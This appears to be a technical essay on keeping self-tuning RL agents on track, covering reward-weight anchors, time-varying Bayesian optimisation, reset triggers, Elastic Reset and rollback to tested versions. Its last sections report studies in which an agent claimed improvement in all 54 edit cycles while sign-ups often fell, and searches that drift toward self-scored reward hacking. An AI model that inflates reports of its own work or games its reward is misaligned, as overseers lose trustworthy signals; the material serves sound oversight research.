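Suppose the designers of the three-policy agent mistakenly trust w = 0.5, where training produces policy B. With a penalty of λ·(w − 0.5)², a self-scored search selects C if λ is below about 0.92 and B if it is above. No value of λ leads to A, the most accurate policy. A strong penalty prevents the collapse to C, but it also prevents the 10-point improvement that a better weight would bring.

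One option is to weaken the anchor as evidence accumulates, as πBO does with its prior and the humanoid study does with its penalty. This makes sense if the outer score measures what the designers want, because the search can then correct a mistake they made in choosing the anchor. In the humanoid study, the score was the return under the original reward, so errors in that reward would remain. In a self-scored search, weakening the anchor would eventually let the weights reach the extreme that the anchor was meant to prevent.

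A floor on accuracy largely avoids the objection because it does not depend on the starting weights. With a floor of 0.75, a constrained search can start at w = 0.5, reject B and look for something better. Designers could also keep a penalty but move its centre only when new weights pass an external test. The weights would then improve only as often as external results arrive, but without those results nobody could tell improvement from drift.

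## When should weights, search memory or policy be reset during a long run?

During a long run, a self-tuning system can clear the search's memory of past trials, return the policy to an earlier version, or return the reward weights to values that people trust. None of these resets corrects a bad outer score. Clearing the memory makes sense when old trials no longer predict new results, which the system can often detect from the search's records. Deciding whether to restore the policy or weights requires an external test, because the agent's internal metrics may be at their best when its accuracy has fallen.

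### Why old trials mislead

In a long run, the same weights can score differently at different times because each search starts from the policy the last one produced. Users may also bring new tasks.

As described earlier, further training can make a weight of w = 0.73 produce policy B instead of A in the three-policy agent. A search scored on accuracy might then have recorded nine results of 0.80 before the change and one of 0.70 after it. An ordinary surrogate treats all ten as noisy measurements of one fixed number, so it estimates about 0.79, and the extra trial reduces the uncertainty in that estimate.

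A damaged policy can also make the search's records misleading. If a search starts from a policy that gives the same wrong answer every time, every answer earns the same accuracy reward, so training has no better answers to reinforce. A trial at w = 1 may then score badly because of the starting policy, but the search will record the low score as a result of the high accuracy weight. One precaution is to start every trial from the same saved policy, so that scores differ only because of the weights and chance.

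### Forgetting at intervals or gradually

Bogunovic, Scarlett and Cevher (2016), in *Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, analysed Bayesian optimisation of a score that keeps changing. If f_t is the score function at step t, their model is

f_{t+1} = √(1−ε)·f_t + √ε·g_{t+1}

where g_{t+1} is a fresh random function from the same Gaussian process and ε, between 0 and 1, sets the rate of change. The true scores of the same weights at two times j steps apart then have a correlation of (1−ε)^(j/2). With ε = 0.03, this is 0.80 after 15 steps, 0.50 after 46 and 0.22 after 100.

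They proposed two algorithms that choose the next trial by maximising an upper confidence bound, μ(w) + √β·σ(w). This is a common alternative to expected improvement and also favours high estimates and high uncertainty.

The first algorithm runs an ordinary search for N trials, then deletes all the data, resets the surrogate and starts again. The second keeps every trial but reduces its influence with age, by multiplying the kernel's correlation by (1−ε)^(age/2). In the earlier example, the surrogate had a prior mean of 0.50, a prior standard deviation of 0.20 and one noise-free result of 0.70. An ordinary surrogate would still estimate the score at those weights as 0.70, with no uncertainty, however old the result. With ε = 0.03 and a result 46 steps old, the second algorithm gives an estimate of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.17, so testing those weights again would provide new information.

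In simulations, gradual forgetting did better than restarts at every rate of change. Both did better than an ordinary search. The restarting search did worst just after each restart, when it had to explore from scratch. In a test on real data, the algorithms had to pick the warmest of 46 temperature sensors every ten minutes for two days. The ordinary search did well at first, but stale data eventually made it barely better than picking sensors at random.

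None of these experiments tuned reward weights, a task that allows far fewer trials. Bogunovic and colleagues set the restart interval in their simulations to about 12·ε^(−1/4) trials for one common kernel, which is 29 for ε = 0.03 and 68 for ε = 0.001. A system that can run only 30 trials a month would spend a large part of its time relearning what it had deleted. Similarly, Bogunovic and colleagues left restarts out of an experiment on traffic data because each day had only 84 measurements.

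Gradual forgetting suits such a system better, but it requires an estimate of ε. In the simulations, setting ε too high did little harm, whereas setting it much too low made results deteriorate quickly, so when in doubt it is safer to let old trials fade too fast. *No-Regret Algorithms for Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization* (2021), by Zhou and Shroff, analyses a simpler alternative, a sliding window that keeps only the latest trials.

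Bogunovic and colleagues prove that if the score keeps changing at a steady rate, the expected total shortfall from the best possible choices grows at least in proportion to the length of the run, whatever method of forgetting is used. A self-tuning system will therefore always lag somewhat behind the best choices, even if its search is ideal and its outer score measures the right thing.

### Restarting after a surprise

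A search can also wait for evidence that its data are out of date. Brunzema, von Rohr and colleagues (2022), in *Event-triggered Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization*, restart the search when a new result y is too far from the surrogate's prediction:

|y − μ(w)| > √ρ·(σ(w) + σ_n), where ρ = 2·ln(π²t²/(3δ))

σ_n is the standard deviation of the measurement noise, t is the number of trials since the last restart, and π is the mathematical constant, not a policy. The designers choose δ, which limits the chance of a false alarm while the score stays the same. After a restart, the search keeps only the result that triggered it.

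This threshold is large. Suppose each trial measures accuracy on 100 questions, which makes σ_n about 0.04 near an accuracy of 0.80. If σ(w) is 0.02, δ is 0.1 and ten trials have passed, √ρ is about 4.0, and the search restarts only if the result misses the prediction by more than 0.24. A switch from policy A to C, which lowers accuracy by 40 percentage points, would nearly always cause a restart, but a switch from A to B, which lowers it by 10, almost never would. With 1,000 questions per trial and a proportionally smaller σ(w), the threshold falls to about 0.08, and the search would usually detect the switch to B as well.

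Brunzema and colleagues used δ = 0.1 in all their main experiments. Restarts after surprises always did better than restarts at fixed intervals, and they also beat gradual forgetting on the temperature data. In another test, the search tuned a controller that balanced a pole on a cart, and the friction rose to 2.5 times its original value at step 100. The search that restarted after surprises found the new best settings, while methods that assumed steady change had trouble doing so. Gradual forgetting still did best in simulations where the rate of change was constant and the algorithm was given that rate.

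The trigger checks only the weights in the current trial, a limitation Brunzema and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the agent is using w = 0.85 and the point where training switches to policy B moves from 0.71 to 0.75. Results at 0.85 still look as expected, so the trigger does not fire. The search's old results for w = 0.73 are now wrong, but the trigger can't detect this until the search tries a weight in that region.

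In a self-scored search, the trigger does not protect against a fall in accuracy. Once such a search has settled at w = 0, policy C earns the predicted 0.98 in every trial. Because the surrogate's prediction is accurate, the trigger does not fire, even though the agent is right 40 per cent of the time.

### Returning the policy to an earlier state

Sending a policy back to its starting point removes the damage along with everything useful it has learned. Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, tried a compromise. Alongside the policy's parameters θ, they kept a moving average θ̄, which they updated after every training step:

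θ̄ ← η·θ̄ + (1−η)·θ

Each reset sets the policy to the averaged parameters, then sets the average back to the original model's parameters. In the versions that also train a value function, which estimates future reward, the reset does not change that function.

They tested the method on a translation task in which the damage is easy to measure. One model translated French into English and a second translated the English into German. Training used only pairs of French and German sentences, so the German could improve while the English in between stopped being proper English. These are the final scores on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, averaged over five seeds:

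| Training | German, the trained goal | English, the separate check |
|---|---|---|
| English model frozen | 30.8 | 36.3 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 33.2 | 29.6 |
| With a penalty for drift | 33.2 | 30.8 |
| With extra training on English | 32.2 | 35.2 |
| With Elastic Reset | 32.9 | 36.3 |

Resets kept the English as good as the frozen model's and lowered the German score by only 0.3 points. Each run had 50,000 updates and two resets. After the first reset, the German score recovered within 5,000 updates, and the English did not fall back to its earlier low. The second reset had a smaller effect. In every run that trained the English model, the English improved at first and then declined, much as accuracy does under confidence rewards.

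With η = 0.99, the value in this experiment, about 99 per cent of the average comes from the latest 460 updates, and the first reset came after 23,000. The formula therefore implies that the reset restored a smoothed version of the recent policy. The recovery in English is rather surprising, although averaging may itself remove some drift. If a policy had been bad for several thousand updates, its average would probably be bad too, so a long-running agent also needs older saved copies.

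### Moving the reference policy forward

Some training runs use "reset" for a step in the opposite direction. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report by Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA, describes about 16,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The reward included a small penalty for drifting from a reference policy. As the model improved and moved away from the reference, this penalty could dominate and slow learning. The team therefore replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy from time to time and cleared the optimiser's state.

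The resets came mainly when validation scores fell or stopped improving. During an extension of the first stage of training, the model's score on programming problems dropped sharply. After a reset, validation scores improved again with the same settings. Over the whole run, scores rose by 14.7 per cent in mathematics, 13.9 per cent in coding and 54.8 per cent on logic puzzles.

The report does not isolate how much of this came from resets. Later stages also added training data, sampled more responses per question and penalised answers that never ended. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) tested resets more directly. Performance dropped substantially when the reset and the drift penalty were removed together, so the contribution of the reset is again unclear. The NVIDIA team's validation set included questions from some of the benchmarks that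 the team used to report its final results, so those benchmarks were not a fully held-out external test.

Moving the reference forward was fairly safe here because most of the reward came from external signals, such as correct answers and passed test cases. With an internal reward, moving the reference can remove the anchor altogether. In the sharpening example earlier, the most common answer's probability reached 93 per cent after three rounds only because each round started from the new policy. With a fixed reference, it would have stopped at 64 per cent.

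*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation of why these resets can help. The researchers found that resets lead training towards flat regions, where a small change in the policy hardly changes the reward, and that a learned reward model tends to be more accurate there. They then penalised steep gradients directly, which worked better than a drift penalty across their experiments.

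The theory of Ackermann and colleagues covers errors that form sharp peaks in the reward. They point out that it does not rule out a broad, flat region where the reward is wrong. Self-consistency may well have this kind of fault, since every policy that always gives the same answer gets the maximum reward. Their work does suggest a warning sign that takes little compute to track. In one run with a language model as judge, the gradient grew as the true reward collapsed, so a system could record the gradient's size at every update and run an external test early if it rises.

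### Why a self-scored search undoes a reset of the weights

Returning the weights to trusted values needs only a stored list of numbers, but the effect lasts only until the search moves them again. Suppose a self-scored search controls the three-policy agent, and the designers reset w to 0.8 every ten periods. If the search takes four periods to get back to w = 0, accuracy is 0.80 for four periods and 0.40 for six, an average of 0.56. For a reset every R periods and a relapse after k, with k no larger than R, the average is

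0.40 + 0.40·k/R

Resetting every five periods raises it to 0.72, and every four raises it to 0.80. But resets that frequent cancel everything the search does, so the designers could fix the weights and save the computation.

If the search keeps the old trial that scored 0.98 at w = 0 in memory, it may return to that weight after a single period, and the average falls to 0.44. Clearing the memory delays the return but doesn't prevent it, because one new trial near w = 0 is enough to find the high score again.

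These figures also assume that the policy recovers as soon as the weights do, but the agent might be stuck with a policy that cannot learn from the external reward. A reset should therefore restore earlier versions of both the weights and the policy, and the search should discard or mark the trials that started from the damaged policy.

When accuracy is the outer score, there is no reason for the search to return to w = 0. In that case, a reset can undo a mistake, such as accepting a bad set of weights that passed its test by luck.

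### Rolling back to the last version that passed

Resetting to trusted starting weights discards every later improvement, and those weights may be mediocre. Rollback instead restores the latest version that passed a held-out external test. This requires the system to save the policy, weights, search memory and test result together each time a version passes.

If accuracy has fallen at a later check, the next step is to test the saved version on the same new questions. Suppose the current version scores 0.70 and the saved one scored 0.80 in January. If the saved version still scores 0.80, the agent has got worse and rollback makes sense. If it now scores 0.69, the questions have probably become harder, and rollback would gain nothing. The search memory then needs a reset instead, because its trials measured performance on the old questions.

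Keeping more than one saved version is worthwhile, since a worse policy sometimes passes an accuracy floor by luck. The test questions also have to be new each time, because repeated selection on the same questions will gradually favour versions that happen to suit them.

### How many questions does a trigger need?

A rollback rule has to distinguish a real fall in accuracy from bad luck. If the normal accuracy p0 is known and the designers want to detect a fall to p1, the standard approximation for a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level with an 80 per cent chance of detection is

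n = [(1.96·√(p0(1−p0)) + 0.84·√(p1(1−p1)))/(p0−p1)]²

Detecting a fall in accuracy from 0.80 to 0.70 takes about 137 questions, or about 293 for each version if the designers also have to measure the normal accuracy. Detecting a fall to 0.40 takes only about a dozen questions, but detecting a fall to 0.78 takes about 3,200. External triggers therefore detect a collapse quickly but a slow decline very late, if at all.

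The delay can be long when outcomes arrive slowly. An agent that gets 20 checked answers a day needs a week to collect 137, and even then it has a one-in-five chance of missing the fall.

Repeated checks also produce false alarms. Only unusually low scores should cause a rollback, but one occurs by chance in about 2.5 per cent of checks. Over 52 weekly checks, the probability of at least one needless rollback is 73 per cent. Requiring a second batch of 137 questions to confirm the result lowers this to about 3 per cent, but the chance of catching a real fall to 0.70 drops from 80 to 64 per cent. The trigger of Brunzema and colleagues needs such a large surprise because it limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole period since the last restart, rather than at each check.

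A sensible compromise is to react immediately to large falls in accuracy, but to small ones only after they are confirmed. Waiting does much less harm when accuracy is 0.70 than when it is 0.40.

### Evidence from agents that revise their own work

No published study appears to have re-tuned reward weights by Bayesian optimisation over a long autonomous run while tracking external accuracy, so it is unknown how often resets would be needed or whether they would work. The closest evidence comes from two 2026 studies of systems that repeatedly revise their own work. Both compare ways of deciding which revisions to keep, but neither tunes reward weights.

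Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, asked a language-model agent to edit a website so that more visitors would sign up. A simulator calculated sign-ups from features of the site, such as the number of steps and the size of the page. The simulator ran on a separate network that the agent could not reach. To confirm this, they placed a secret string on that network before each run and checked that the agent could not retrieve it.

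They compared three ways of deciding whether to accept a change:

- The agent's own report that it had improved the site.
- The verdict of a stronger language model, which read the files, the changes and its own earlier verdicts.
- The simulator's count, with acceptance only if sign-ups had risen.

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but sign-ups stayed the same or fell in 56 per cent of them. With self-reports as the test, every change passed, and later changes reduced sign-ups by 19 per cent from the best version the agent had reached. The stronger model was not much of a safeguard. Although its instructions warned that decorative changes could put visitors off, 44 per cent of the changes it accepted made the site worse. It also rejected 38 per cent of the real improvements.

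The same model made no false acceptances on a second task, where the files contained all the evidence of success. Park and Choi conclude that what an evaluator can observe matters more than how capable it is. Checking an agent's output is enough only if the output shows whether the agent succeeded, which fits the distinction between internal and external signals.

Accepting a change only after an external check is a form of rollback, because a rejected change leaves the previous version in place. The check also seems to account for most of the benefit. In a preliminary pilot with simulated visitors, sign-ups averaged 110 when the agent learned only whether each change had passed, and 113 when it also saw the numbers. The simulator reused the same random numbers in every cycle of a run, so even a small rise was a real effect of the change. A live website would need many visitors to distinguish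 a small rise from chance.

External metrics such as accuracy can also hide a collapse. *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), from a group at Massachusetts General Hospital, describes a system that repeatedly refined its own prompts for detecting symptoms in clinical text. Its sensitivity, the share of real cases it found, swung between 1.0 and 0.0 from one version to another. The swings were worst for the rarest symptom, long COVID "brain fog", which had a prevalence of 3 per cent. At one point the system was 95 per cent accurate on this symptom but detected nobody who had it.

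A system that always answered "no" would have been 97 per cent accurate, so overall accuracy was the wrong test. Rare symptoms also make sensitivity hard to measure. In a sample of 100 patients with three real cases, sensitivity can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100 per cent, and a few changed answers can move it from 0 to 100. A held-out external test should therefore include enough rare but important cases to measure sensitivity reliably, and report them separately.

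The MGH group first added a guiding agent that watched the process and intervened when it went wrong, but this failed. When the system was finding too few cases, the agent pushed it to find more and it overshot, and the next correction overshot in the other direction. The group then used a selector agent, which chose the best version from the whole history after the run had finished. This prevented the collapse, and the chosen versions beat keyword lists written by experts by 331 per cent on brain fog and 7 per cent on chest pain.

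The MGH group conclude from this that people in general should not try to steer an unstable process. Three symptoms and one system are limited evidence for such a broad claim, although Park and Choi's pilot also suggests that most of the benefit comes from selection. The selector had an easier task than a live system would, since nobody depended on the versions it rejected. An agent in use cannot wait for the end of the run, so it would have to keep running the last version that passed while the search tests new ones separately.
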